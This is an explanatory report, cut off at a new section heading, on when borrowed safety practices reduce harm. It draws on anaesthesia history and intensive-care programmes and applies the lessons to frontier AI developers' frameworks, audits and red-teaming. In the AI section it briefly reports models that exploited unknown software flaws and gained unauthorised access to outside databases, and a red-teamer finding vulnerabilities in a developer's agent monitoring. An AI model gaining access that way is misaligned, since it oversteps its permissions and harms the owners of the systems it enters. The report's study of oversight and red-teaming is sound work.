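# When borrowed safety practices work, and whether frontier AI developers meet the conditions

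## What it means for a safety practice to transfer

Hazardous industries have developed many safety practices. Pilots work through checklists before take-off, nuclear operators write out the argument that a plant is safe, and airlines collect reports of near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Other fields copy these practices. Medicine has done so for decades, and frontier AI developers have done so since 2023. These developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some borrowed practices have saved lives, with anaesthesia as the standard example, but many have turned into paperwork that no longer affects what anyone does.

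A safety practice transfers from one field to another when the new field adopts it and suffers less harm because of it. An organisation can announce a checklist in an afternoon, but it is much harder to establish whether fewer people get hurt afterwards and whether the checklist is the reason.

### Practice, mechanism and surroundings

A practice is the part that another organisation could copy directly, such as a checklist, a reporting form or an audit schedule. The mechanism is whatever reduces harm when people use the practice. *How and under what circumstances do quality improvement collaboratives lead to better outcomes?* (2020), a review of health-care improvement programmes, treats a programme's activities as a resource offered to participants and looks for the mechanism in how they respond. That response depends on context, such as whether staff trust the data and whether a manager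 will act on it.

Observers easily mistake a practice for the mechanism that makes it work, as many did with the Michigan Keystone project. In the 2000s, more than 100 intensive care units in Michigan sharply cut bloodstream infections from central lines, the catheters that doctors thread into a large vein. The units used a checklist of five steps: wash hands, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, use full sterile barriers, prefer the vein under the collarbone, and take out any line the patient no longer needs. Some accounts credited the checklist alone, but *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) describes a fuller explanation that researchers worked out afterwards. Units wanted to keep up with their peers, and met often enough to know how their peers were doing. Clinicians came to see the infections as a problem they could solve themselves. Infection counts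 put pressure on units that lagged behind, and the organisers relied on persuasion, occasionally backed by threats. Copying the checklist alone would not reproduce any of this, or the support it needed: workshops every six months for all the units together, and infection counts from specialists outside the units.

### Adoption, implementation and effect

A transfer has three stages. Adoption means that an organisation announces it has the practice. Implementation means that people carry it out as intended. Effect means that harm falls as a result.

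Suppose a ferry company copies an airline's pre-departure checklist. Head office announces it in March, which completes adoption. Crews go through every item honestly before each sailing and confirm that the bow doors are shut and the lifejackets aboard, so implementation is good too. But the company's injuries have always come from lorries sliding about on the car deck in rough weather, and the list has no item on lashing them down. Eleven people got hurt the year before, and eleven get hurt the year after. (On a ship whose crew tick the boxes after leaving harbour, the practice would already have failed at implementation.)

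England's attempt to reproduce Keystone showed a similar gap between adoption and implementation. A government agency ran the programme, Matching Michigan, from April 2009 to March 2011, and 96% of the country's adult intensive care units took part. Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, including 17 participants. They concluded that one of the 17 had transformed its practices, five had stepped up existing efforts and 11 had changed little. The package also differed slightly from the original. Each unit attended two training events instead of Michigan's regular gatherings, and chose its own method of counting infections. The recommended steps had been English policy since 2007, whereas they were new to the Michigan units.

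Even so, the final infection rate was 1.48 per 1,000 patient-days of catheter use, close to the 1.4 at the end of Keystone, so comparing only the final rates would suggest that the transfer had succeeded.

### Secular trends

However, infections in England were falling anyway. Units joined Matching Michigan in stages, and those still waiting to join improved as fast as those already in it. Infections acquired outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell at the same rate. Improvement that would have happened without a programme is called a secular trend, and evaluators can mistake it for the programme's effect.

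The change that an organisation sees after it introduces a practice is the effect of the practice plus the trend, and a before-and-after comparison gives only the total. To separate them an evaluator needs similar sites without the practice:

effect ≈ change at sites with the practice − change at comparison sites

*Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions* (Chen, Hemming and colleagues, 2015) describes four health-care programmes that showed little or no effect once the background trend was subtracted. In one, the share of HIV patients whose virus was under control rose from 41% to 52% at clinics that joined an improvement scheme. It also rose from 44% to 50% at clinics outside the scheme, which leaves 5 of the 11 percentage points that a before-and-after comparison would attribute to the scheme. Chance could explain that difference (p = 0.18). In another, a randomised trial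 of hospital emergency teams, the rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions fell by 0.39 per 1,000 admissions in hospitals with the teams and by 1.41 in hospitals without them. *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* describes a trial in which a small apparent benefit reversed direction once the analysts adjusted for time, though the adjusted estimate was too uncertain to rule out a benefit.

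Chen and colleagues point out that the alarm that prompts someone to launch a programme also prompts everybody else to act, so the programme starts when outcomes are already improving, which they call a rising tide. Comparison sites may have improved by adopting much the same measures on their own, in which case a null result is weak evidence about whether the measures work. Some programmes have also outperformed the trend. Training for operating-theatre teams produced a significant fall in surgical deaths even though annual mortality in the control group fell 7%. Keystone probably worked too, because although its first evaluation could not establish cause, hospitals that used the programme in a later randomised trial improved faster than the trend.

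In AI, by contrast, the underlying trend may well be towards more incidents. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of California's frontier AI law, describe models that have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They expect more such incidents as capabilities improve. If so, incidents could rise even while a useful practice was in place, and a year with few incidents at one developer would be weak evidence about its safety work. A comparison group is also hard to find, since the leading developers adopted similar practices within a few years of one another.

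### Three principles for borrowing

Medicine has the longest record of disappointment with borrowed tools and has produced some of the clearest advice on borrowing them. In the *BMJ* article *Can we import improvements from industry to healthcare?*, Macrae and Stewart (2019) examined what became of methods taken mainly from aviation and set out three principles.

Borrowers should first understand how the two settings differ by comparing the actual work done in each. Macrae and Stewart estimate that health care is perhaps twenty industries, and "aviation" covers mechanics and system designers as well as pilots, so comparing "medicine" with "aviation" is of almost no use to a hospital. They see a plausible match between anaesthesia and a nuclear control room, where people monitor a technical process, and another between general practice and aircraft maintenance, where people diagnose faults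 in relative isolation. For AI, the AI Frontiers commentary *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) notes two differences that make borrowing awkward. New models can make a risk assessment obsolete within months, and many AI risks involve an adversary. The commentary therefore recommends borrowing methods from finance and cybersecurity, and expresses caution about slow-moving industries such as nuclear power.

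The second principle is to pay attention to the organisation that supports the tool. In nuclear power, trained in-house investigators follow up incidents separately from any process that assigns blame, and their findings typically lead to changes such as redesigned equipment. Health services copied incident reporting but often left out the investigators. England's national system was collecting over two million reports a year by 2019, and Macrae and Stewart judge that reporting had almost become an end in itself. Airline crews use checklists after training together for emergencies and learning a standard way of talking to one another. Hospitals often adopted checklists without this preparation, hoping that using them would turn staff into a team.

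Last, borrowers should reinvent the tool instead of importing it ready-made. In 2017 England set up a national body to investigate safety risks across health care, modelled on those for railways, shipping and aviation. Like them, it kept its investigations separate from blame and punishment. But hospitals have no flight recorders, and patients' families are often the only people who have seen the whole course of care, so investigators had to find other evidence and involve families throughout.

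Macrae and Stewart argue from experience and chosen examples. They cite no trial comparing hospitals that followed the principles with hospitals that ignored them, and they had both worked for the investigation body they use as one of their examples. Matching Michigan gives the second principle some independent support, because its designers kept most of Keystone's content but lost much of the organisation around it.

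### What frontier AI developers have borrowed

Most of the borrowing involves five practices. The most prominent is the safety framework, a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities in its models to the safeguards it says it will apply. These commitments are usually conditional. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must have certain protections in place before releasing it. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy. All twelve described safeguards for released models, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

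These documents change quickly. Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, building it around published risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and issued three more versions by the end of May, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026) took effect in July. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to meet its framework's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold, which calls for stronger safeguards. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was already rewriting that framework. Frameworks are also no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one, and New York and Illinois have followed with similar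 rules.

The early frameworks had the outline of industrial risk management, but it is unclear how much developers borrowed from it. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, found that the frameworks generally did not build on the risk-management literature or even refer to it, and that no developer had stated explicitly how much risk it would tolerate. Such a limit is central to industrial risk management. In American aviation, the regulator set it at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. According to Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, government agencies also commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear energy, food and pharmaceuticals.

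Safety cases have a clearer origin. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written it into their frameworks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI safety cases concentrate on release, whereas safety engineers build the argument from first design to decommissioning.

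Incident reporting, usually modeled on aviation, now has some legal force in AI. Under Senate Bill 53, California receives reports of serious incidents, but according to Singer and colleagues, the state still has to decide how to sort them. Developers also have internal reporting channels. In early 2026, Anthropic gave employees more ways to report breaches of its framework, under a policy that also covers retaliation.

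Finance offers the richest precedent for outside audit, with independent accountants examining confidential books. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define the AI equivalent as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. They judged that, as of December 2025, auditing in this full sense did not yet exist, and most evaluators saw only what ordinary users could see. Access has since grown at some companies. METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports during 2026, and in November OpenAI announced on-site work by METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

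Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Brundage and colleagues draw lessons for it from penetration testing, in which security specialists try to break into a client's network. Anthropic long paid outsiders to find ways around its safeguards, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that by October the company had built an automated system to match their combined findings on biological weapons. People still do some red-teaming by hand. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

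Each of the five practices has clearly moved past adoption in at least some companies, but Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) are sceptical that they reduce harm. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, they argue that safety is a property of the whole system of people, incentives and machines, and they call audits and documentation that cover only the model "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals".

### Six conditions

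Six conditions may explain why some borrowed practices reduce harm and others become ritual compliance, in which people keep up the visible form without the actions that would make it work. One is fit, which means the practice addresses a hazard that people in the new field understand. Another is feedback that shows people whether the practice is working. A third is professional ownership, which means practitioners treat the practice as their own standard rather than an order from outside. Safety staff may also need the authority to stop work. The last two conditions are sanctions that penalise the organisation for neglecting the practice and independent inspection that lets outsiders check what its people do.

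These are hypotheses drawn from a small number of cases. Researchers mostly proposed the explanations after they knew how the cases had turned out, as with Keystone, and successful and failed transfers tend to differ in many ways. Michigan and England differed in who led the programme, how often units met, how new the steps were and who counted the infections, so comparing those two cases alone cannot show which difference mattered. The conditions may also conflict with one another. Many English intensive care staff saw the government's earlier infection-control drive as harsh and coercive, and some saw Matching Michigan as a continuation of it. The threat of sanctions seems to have weakened professional ownership of the programme there.

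## How anaesthesia became safer

General anaesthetics suppress breathing, and many operations also call for drugs that paralyse the muscles, so the anaesthetist often has to breathe for the patient. A tube goes into the windpipe, and a ventilator or a hand-squeezed bag pushes oxygen and anaesthetic gas through it. The patient can suffer brain damage within minutes if a hose comes off, the wrong gas flows, or the tube goes into the gullet and sends the oxygen to the stomach. Around 1980, American estimates of deaths due solely to anaesthesia ranged from 1 to 12 per 10,000, according to KevinMD's *The most feared medical specialty* (2015). Much of the change that followed began in Boston, and by about 2000 other doctors were treating the specialty as a model of safety.

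### Collecting near misses

Histories of anaesthesia safety usually start with Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital. *Pioneer in Patient Safety and Simulation Speaks at the International Forum* (Greenberg, 2018) recounts that Cooper once watched a teaching session in which someone deliberately put a fault into an anaesthesia machine. A patient was harmed, and Cooper had not felt able to speak up in front of people with more authority.

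In 1978 Cooper and his colleagues published a study of preventable mishaps in anaesthesia. They used the critical incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan had developed for American military aviation during the Second World War. Investigators ask practitioners to describe particular events that went wrong or nearly did, then look for patterns in the accounts. The team held 47 interviews with anaesthesiologists (doctors who specialise in anaesthesia) at one teaching hospital and collected 359 incidents. Human error accounted for 82% of them and outright equipment failure for 14%. Breathing hoses came apart, and staff changed gas flows by accident or picked up the wrong syringe. The team also blamed the design of the equipment for many of the human errors.

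Each interview captured an unknown fraction of what the person had seen, so the study could rank types of incident but not establish how often any of them happened. Some findings also varied from place to place. In early results from a second hospital, handovers between anaesthetists during an operation caused as many incidents as they uncovered, which differed sharply from the original finding. *An analysis of major errors and equipment failures in anesthesia management* (Cooper, Newbower and Kitz, 1984) extended the work to 139 interviews and more than 1,000 incidents, and proposed ways to prevent or detect them.

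Earlier researchers had mostly counted deaths. Gaba (2000) writes in *Anaesthesiology as a model for patient safety in health care* that many of those studies were limited in scope and used techniques too different for their results to be compared. Near misses are much more common than deaths, so a single hospital could supply enough of them to study.

### Malpractice premiums and a television programme

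While Cooper was collecting incidents, anaesthesiologists were finding it hard to get insurance. Anaesthesia made up only about 3% or 4% of malpractice claims against American doctors but more than 10% of the money paid out, according to *Risk Modification in Anesthesiology*, from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), which the specialty set up in 1985. The injuries were severe, and very often the cause was a breathing tube in the gullet that nobody had noticed. Anaesthesiologists commonly paid two or three times as much for cover as other doctors. For one in Tucson, Arizona, the annual premium rose from $20,000 or less to $50,000.

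Doctors could respond by lobbying for laws that limited payouts, the usual approach at the time, or by trying to injure fewer patients. Ellison Pierce, a senior officer of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA), focused on safety.

In 1982 ABC's *20/20* broadcast "The Deep Sleep: 6,000 Will Die or Suffer Brain Damage". Cooper (2007), in *The APSF*, recalls that many patients who arrived for surgery the next day asked whether their anaesthetist would use an oxygen analyser, which measures the oxygen in the gas going to the patient. In most cases the answer was probably no, though hospitals soon corrected this. In *Evolution of Anesthesia Patient Safety Movement*, a reply to a reader's letter, the anaesthesiologists Warner and Warner date the safety movement from this broadcast and the insurance crisis. They write that progress before 1982 had been steady but slow.

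### The Harvard standards

CRICO, an insurer owned by the Harvard medical community, provided malpractice cover to Harvard's teaching hospitals. In the mid-1980s, CRICO's director of loss prevention told the heads of the anaesthesia departments that their losses were excessive and implored them to deal with the causes. The department heads appointed a committee that included Cooper, who describes its work in a letter in PSQH, *CRICO’s Patient Safety Leadership*. The chairman, John Eichhorn, reviewed the insurer's files on closed claims and found that the most important problem they had in common was inadequate monitoring of the patient.

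The committee responded with a short list of compulsory rules, which took effect at Harvard's nine hospitals in 1985 (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987, *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School*). An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout and take blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes. Staff had to display the heart trace and monitor breathing and circulation continuously, using at least one method from a list for the monitoring. Every machine needed an oxygen analyser, and every ventilator needed an alarm for disconnected hoses. Staff also had to keep a means of taking the patient's temperature within reach.

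Most anaesthetists would have said they already did nearly all of this, as the committee intended. It expected some influential older colleagues to resist any requirement they thought unnecessary, so it chose rules that were easy to accept and would set a precedent for having rules at all. It left out the pulse oximeter, a new device that measures oxygen in the blood, after an argument that almost split the committee. Eichhorn reported that the expected resistance never appeared, which is less surprising given how easy the rules were to accept. The rules could still matter a great deal for the few anaesthetists who did not already follow them, since insurance files from across the country showed that even basic monitoring had been missing in many accidents.

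The committee members were also concerned about their independence. They warned that pressure to control medical costs and guarantee results might lead outsiders to impose rules that doctors would like much less. They urged other hospitals to copy the process of writing standards more than the standards themselves. England's Matching Michigan programme later did nearly the opposite by giving intensive care units a finished set of steps.

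### The foundation and the national standards

In 1984 Cooper, Pierce and a colleague brought 50 specialists to Boston for a symposium on preventable deaths and injuries in anaesthesia. The symposium gave Pierce the idea for the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF). The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) gave $100,000, and two makers of anaesthetic equipment, Ohmeda and Puritan Bennett, provided matching gifts. The 40 board members included manufacturers and three nurse anaesthetists, despite political disputes between the nurses and the doctors. To set up the review of research grants, the founders recruited Arthur Keats, who doubted that anyone could do credible research on patient safety. Cooper explains that they wanted him "to be sure we didn't fool ourselves". Some projects failed, including a symposium that almost nobody signed up for. But Gaba counts 159 publications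 from the first 13 years of grants, which totalled about $1.5 million.

Companies that sold equipment to anaesthetists were therefore helping to fund and govern a body that campaigned for more equipment. Warner and Stoelting write in *Our Founders and Their Gift of Core Principles* (2020) that a shared commitment to patient safety overcame any concern about conflicts of interest. Both men had served as the foundation's president, so this is an insiders' view. The foundation strongly supported pulse oximetry, and later capnography, before any trial had shown that either saved lives.

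The ASA's Closed Claims Project meanwhile did nationally what Eichhorn had done with CRICO's files, collecting records of finished malpractice cases from many insurers and looking for causes. In one analysis of 1,175 claims, reviewers concluded that pulse oximetry and capnography together "could be expected" to help prevent injuries, according to Islam and Auerbach's evidence review for the US government, *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*. Such a judgement is easier to make when reviewers already know that the case ended badly. The files also leave out the many patients who had no such monitor and came to no harm.

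In October 1986 the ASA adopted national monitoring standards similar in scope to Harvard's. The same few people did much of the work. Eichhorn (2025), in *The Anesthesia Patient Foundation at 40 Years*, notes that he had chaired the Harvard group and was by then secretary of the ASA's standards committee and editor of the foundation's newsletter. He describes the national standards as mandatory, whereas Gaba calls them voluntary. No regulator enforced them, but they became the accepted standard of care, which courts use to judge negligence, so an anaesthetist who ignored them would have had trouble defending a lawsuit. The ASA later updated them to require pulse oximetry, and capnography during general anaesthesia.

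Islam and Auerbach found that virtually all American anaesthesiologists kept to the standards. Gaba was less sure, and reported reliable anecdotes, some from reputable hospitals, of paralysed patients on ventilators with no anaesthetist in the room.

### What the equipment does

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger or an earlobe and estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Blood changes colour as it loses oxygen, but skin, bone and veins also absorb light, and they differ from person to person. In 1974 Takuo Aoyagi, an engineer at the Japanese company Nihon Kohden, found a way round this. Only arterial blood pulses with the heartbeat, so the pulsing part of the signal can be separated from the rest. His prototype measured light at two wavelengths, 630 and 900 nanometres, and calculated a ratio of ratios:

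R = (AC₆₃₀ ÷ DC₆₃₀) ÷ (AC₉₀₀ ÷ DC₉₀₀)

Here AC is the size of the pulsation and DC is the total intensity of the light. As oxygen falls, the blood absorbs more of the red light at 630 nanometres and R rises. The device converts R into a percentage. *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* (Miyasaka, Shelley and colleagues, 2021) describes how development stalled in Japan for lack of commercial and clinical interest. American companies released fingertip versions about ten years later, when anaesthesiologists in the United States were already worried about safety, and the device spread from there.

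A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the gas that the patient breathes out. The stomach gives off very little carbon dioxide, so if the tube is in the gullet, the trace goes flat within a few breaths. The same happens if the tube has come loose from the ventilator. The blood can stay well oxygenated for some time after breathing stops, so a capnograph usually gives an earlier warning than an oximeter. In the tribute, the anaesthesiologist Shosuke Takahashi estimates that a heart monitor gives about 10 seconds' notice of an imminent cardiac arrest, a pulse oximeter a minute and a capnograph several minutes.

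Both monitors depend on somebody noticing and acting, but incompatible gas connectors do not. In one common design, the socket that holds a gas cylinder has two metal pins that fit into matching holes in the cylinder's valve. Their positions differ for each gas, so a nitrous oxide cylinder does not fit in the oxygen socket. Hose fittings similarly differ by gas.

However, a connector prevents mix-ups only at the joint where it is fitted. In 1987 two patients at a hospital in Kyushu, Japan, died after breathing pure nitrous oxide, because builders had mixed up the supply pipes during construction. The connectors matched, but the wrong gas was already in the pipe. An oxygen analyser can catch that mistake because it tests the gas itself. Eichhorn lists wrong-gas accidents among the problems that have recurred throughout the foundation's 40 years.

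### Simulators

Pilots had long practised emergencies in simulators. The foundation gave its first research grant, in 1986, to David Gaba at Stanford. He had helped develop one of the first realistic mannequin simulators and wanted to study how anaesthesiologists solved problems in an operating theatre. Simulation suits a field where disasters are rare, because in an afternoon a trainee can face several emergencies that might not come up in years of practice. Instructors can also let a mistake play out, whereas with a real patient they would have to step in.

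Harvard's anaesthesia chiefs later asked CRICO to reward doctors for taking a one-day simulator course in managing crises. Doctors who take the course and complete some shorter activities now pay 35% less for malpractice insurance than those who do not. Cooper writes that anaesthesia malpractice costs continued to fall, but he does not compare the two groups, and careful doctors may be more likely to sign up. Simulator training spread slowly elsewhere. In 2000 Gaba wrote that only a tiny minority of anaesthetists had access to advanced simulation, and that nobody required them to keep training or to have their skills assessed.

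### Why anaesthesia and not another specialty?

Gaba gives several reasons for the specialty's success. As anaesthesia became more technical, it attracted capable people, some with engineering backgrounds, who looked to aviation and other hazardous industries for ideas. Anaesthetics also do not cure the patient, which tends to make the people who give them cautious. The insurance crisis then forced the whole profession to take safety seriously. Perhaps most important, in his view, strong leaders were willing to admit that care was imperfect and that they could study safety like any other medical problem.

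Warner and Warner, in *The Evolution of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Movement in America* (2021), agree about the crisis and the leaders but emphasise organisation more. They describe simultaneous crises in safety and insurance. Pierce's small group sat on both the foundation's board and the ASA's committees, so the people who identified a problem could also write the standard, raise money for research and bring in manufacturers. On their account, good leaders would have achieved much less without those posts.

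The two explanations are compatible, and both come from insiders. Gaba was the foundation's secretary and had licensed simulator technology to a manufacturer. Neuhaus, Grawe and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of “To Err Is Human” on patient safety in anesthesiology*, add that anaesthesia was probably the first medical specialty to draw on the research into accidents and human error that grew after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. They believe this did far more for patients than technology alone, but their study analysed 1,036 publications and cannot test that. They found that collaboration with safety researchers from outside health care dwindled after the 1990s and that research in the specialty became more managerial.

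### How far did deaths fall?

The best-known figures come from *To Err Is Human*, the Institute of Medicine's report on medical error. *Patient Safety*, an article for anaesthesiologists, quotes the report's claim that the specialty cut mortality from two deaths per 10,000 anaesthetics to one per 200,000 to 300,000, which would be a 40- to 60-fold improvement. The report dated the higher rate to the 1980s.

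Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, went looking for the evidence. He found 23 published mortality rates for 1955 to 1992, and they varied enormously. Researchers had put deaths related to anaesthesia anywhere between 1 in 1,388 and 1 in 85,708. Some had counted only deaths on the operating table, others every death within 30 days. When he plotted the rates over time he found no downward trend. He then added his own data from two university hospital networks between 1992 and 1999. Panels of colleagues there had reviewed every death that occurred during or within two days of a procedure, out of 184,472 anaesthetics. The rate depended heavily on which deaths he counted:

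| Deaths counted | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths within two days | 347 | 1 in 532 |
| Those to which an error by anaesthesia staff contributed | 14 | 1 in 13,000 |
| Those in which that error was a major contribution | 4 | 1 in 46,000 |
| Those with an error and legal action, among healthy or mildly ill patients only | 1 | 1 in 127,000 |

Lagasse concluded that the rate of deaths involving anaesthetic error had been stable over the decade at about 1 in 13,000. That is not much better than the Institute of Medicine's supposed starting point of 1 in 5,000, and far worse than its later figure of 1 in 200,000.

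The only published rate he found as low as 1 in 200,000 came from Eichhorn's review of accidents at the Harvard hospitals, and he suggested that the Institute may have relied on it. Eichhorn used reports to the insurer to count deaths during surgery that were due solely to anaesthesia, in patients who were healthy or mildly ill. His data covered 1976 to 1988, mostly before the monitoring standards, so the low rate cannot show that mortality fell after the 1980s. Specialists noticed at the time that the rate depended on which deaths were counted. In an exchange printed with Keenan's review, *Has Anesthesia Mortality Been Decreased?*, another doctor pointed out that the Harvard data and a British inquiry both gave 0.05 deaths per 10,000, or 1 in 200,000, when they counted only deaths caused by anaesthesia alone.

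Eichhorn's figures allow a direct comparison of the years before and after the standards, but they include very few accidents. He found 11 major accidents due solely to anaesthesia in about a million cases. Eight were preventable failures to ventilate the patient or supply enough oxygen, and only one of the accidents happened after the standards came in. Islam and Auerbach note that the difference was not statistically significant. A rough calculation shows why. If a quarter of the cases came after the change and the standards had no effect, chance alone would still leave one or none of eight accidents in the later period about 37% of the time.

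Cooper and Gaba answered Lagasse in an editorial, *No Myth: Anesthesia Is a Model for Addressing Patient Safety*, which defended anaesthesia as an example of how to address patient safety. Their defence does not depend on a 40-fold fall in deaths, and Gaba had already conceded in 2000 that the extent of the improvement and the reasons for it were open to debate. The disputed numbers are still in use. Greenberg, reporting on a lecture that Cooper gave in 2017, wrote that mortality in healthy patients had fallen from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200,000, and cited Lagasse's paper for both figures.

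The overall death rate could also stay flat while care improved, because safer anaesthesia lets surgeons operate on sicker people. In the hospitals Lagasse studied, about 1 in 10,800 of the healthiest patients died within two days of a procedure, compared with 1 in 119 of those with severe, life-threatening disease. A modest shift towards sicker patients could therefore cancel out a large improvement in care. Comparing equally sick patients over several decades would require records that few hospitals kept.

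Other evidence points towards improvement. Data in Cooper's lecture showed that malpractice premiums for anaesthesia fell about fivefold between 1987 and 2015. APSF's *Anesthesiology Continues to Improve Patient Safety* (2021) reports that annual claims per 100 American anaesthesiologists fell from 4.9 in 2010 to 3.2 in 2019, the largest drop of any specialty. The comparison is useful because a general decline in lawsuits would have affected every specialty. But claims are a poor record of error. Only three of the 14 deaths that Lagasse's panels linked to anaesthetic error led to legal action. In a later review of 785,467 procedures in the south-eastern United States, investigators judged that anaesthesia caused four deaths and contributed to 18 more, or about 1 in 36,000 altogether. That is lower than Lagasse's rate, though the two sets of reviewers may have used different standards for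 attributing deaths to anaesthesia.

Anaesthesia very probably became safer, especially for healthy patients, but nobody knows by how much. Warner and Cole's *APSF 2000–2025* (2025) describes an "exponential" reduction in harm from the 1980s to 2000, followed by slower progress. Lagasse's data cast doubt on whether harm fell that steeply.

### What a trial could and could not show

A randomised trial avoids the problem of changing definitions and patients because the same hospitals treat both groups in the same years. In the largest trial of its kind, published in 1993, Moller and colleagues randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients in Denmark to be monitored with a pulse oximeter or not, both in the operating theatre and in the recovery room. Staff diagnosed low blood oxygen 19 times as often in the oximeter group, and often gave those patients more oxygen in the recovery room. Twelve patients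 with the monitor and 26 without showed signs that the heart muscle was short of blood. But 10% of the oximeter group had complications after surgery, against 9.4% of the others, a difference that chance could explain, and the same number of patients died in hospital in each group.

The trial was far too small to show whether oximeters prevent deaths from anaesthesia. Suppose such deaths occur at a rate of 1 per 10,000 and a monitor cuts this to 0.5. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each arm is:

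n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. The figure 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power). With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.00005:

n ≈ 7.84 × 0.00015 ÷ 0.0000000025 ≈ 470,000

Both arms together would need about 940,000 patients, 45 times as many as Moller's team enrolled. The team had about 10,400 patients in each arm, so if the monitor halved the death rate, they could have expected about one anaesthetic death without it and half a death with it. As anaesthesia becomes safer, a trial needs even more patients. If the starting death rate were 1 in 200,000, detecting a halving would take about 9.4 million patients in each arm.

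The null result is stronger evidence about complications as a whole, which are much more common. By the same formula, the trial was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the complication rate from 9.4% to about 8.3%. Pulse oximetry therefore probably does not prevent a large share of surgical complications, but it may still prevent some of the rare disasters it was meant to prevent. In a questionnaire, 18% of the anaesthesiologists in the Danish trial said that an oximeter had at some point helped them avoid a serious event.

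A smaller experiment shows more directly that the oximeter changes what happens to patients. Cote, Rolf and Liu (1991) monitored children during surgery but hid some of the readings from the anaesthetist. When the oximeter was hidden, 31 children had a major drop in blood oxygen, compared with 12 when it was visible. Hiding the capnograph made no difference to the number of major drops. Anaesthetists who could see the oximeter therefore prevented or corrected many drops, although the study did not establish how many would have caused lasting harm.

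Islam and Auerbach doubt that an adequate trial measuring deaths is feasible. They expect future studies to give every patient standard monitoring, because it is now normal care. In *What is the Incidence and Common Cause of Anesthetic Death in 2014?*, Dutton considers anaesthetic deaths too rare for statistics and would rather investigate each one in detail, a return to something like Cooper's method of 1978.

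### Borrowed, invented and bought

Anaesthesia only partly deserves its reputation as a successful case of borrowing. Anaesthesiologists took the critical incident technique from aviation, along with the idea of practising emergencies in a simulator. They took the idea that disasters often result from a system's design as well as from one person's mistake from the study of industrial accidents. Checklists for anaesthesia machines also followed an aviation example, long before the surgical checklist.

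By contrast, the specialty itself created the monitoring standards, the Closed Claims Project and the foundation. Hospitals bought the oximeters and capnographs, drug companies supplied safer medicines, and training improved over the same years. Islam and Auerbach report that some experts credit training and new drugs as much as the monitoring standards, and nobody has managed to separate their effects.

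Anaesthesiologists mainly borrowed a way of finding out what was going wrong, then wrote rules for the hazards they found. This resembles Macrae and Stewart's advice to reinvent a tool instead of importing it, but it also makes anaesthesia weak evidence that copying another industry's finished procedures will reduce harm.

Four of the six candidate conditions were clearly present. Fit was good, because the incident studies and closed claims had identified the hazards, above all failures to get oxygen into the patient, before the committee wrote any rules. Feedback was fast at the bedside, where a monitor showed within seconds or minutes whether the patient was in trouble. It was much slower for the profession as a whole, which had to rely on claims and incident reports. Professional ownership was strong, since anaesthesiologists studied their own errors and wrote their own standards. Malpractice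 premiums supplied the sanction. They made accidents expensive for every anaesthesiologist, including those who had never had one, and CRICO later used a discount to encourage training. (Insurance works differently in the nuclear industry.)

The threat of sanctions seems to have strengthened ownership at Harvard but weakened it in Matching Michigan. One likely reason is that CRICO demanded fewer injuries but let the anaesthesiologists decide how to prevent them. It also gave them the files they needed to work that out.

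Independent inspection was much weaker. Islam and Auerbach found no mandatory American regulations on monitoring, and CRICO mainly saw cases that had already led to claims. There is also little in these histories about authority to stop work. Cooper's silence at the teaching session suggests that such authority was missing where he worked, and in his 2017 lecture he still described the relationship between surgeons and anaesthetists as an almost entirely ignored part of patient safety. He also warned that pressure to perform more operations could undo some of the gains.

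## How safety practices turn into ritual compliance

Anaesthetists wrote their monitoring rules for themselves. The surgical safety checklist that the World Health Organization (WHO) published in 2008 was instead for everyone in the operating theatre, including surgeons and nurses, to go through aloud together. Thousands of hospitals adopted it, and many soon reported using it in almost every operation. But researchers who watched operations in several countries often saw teams skip parts of the list that were recorded as complete.

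### What counts as ritual compliance

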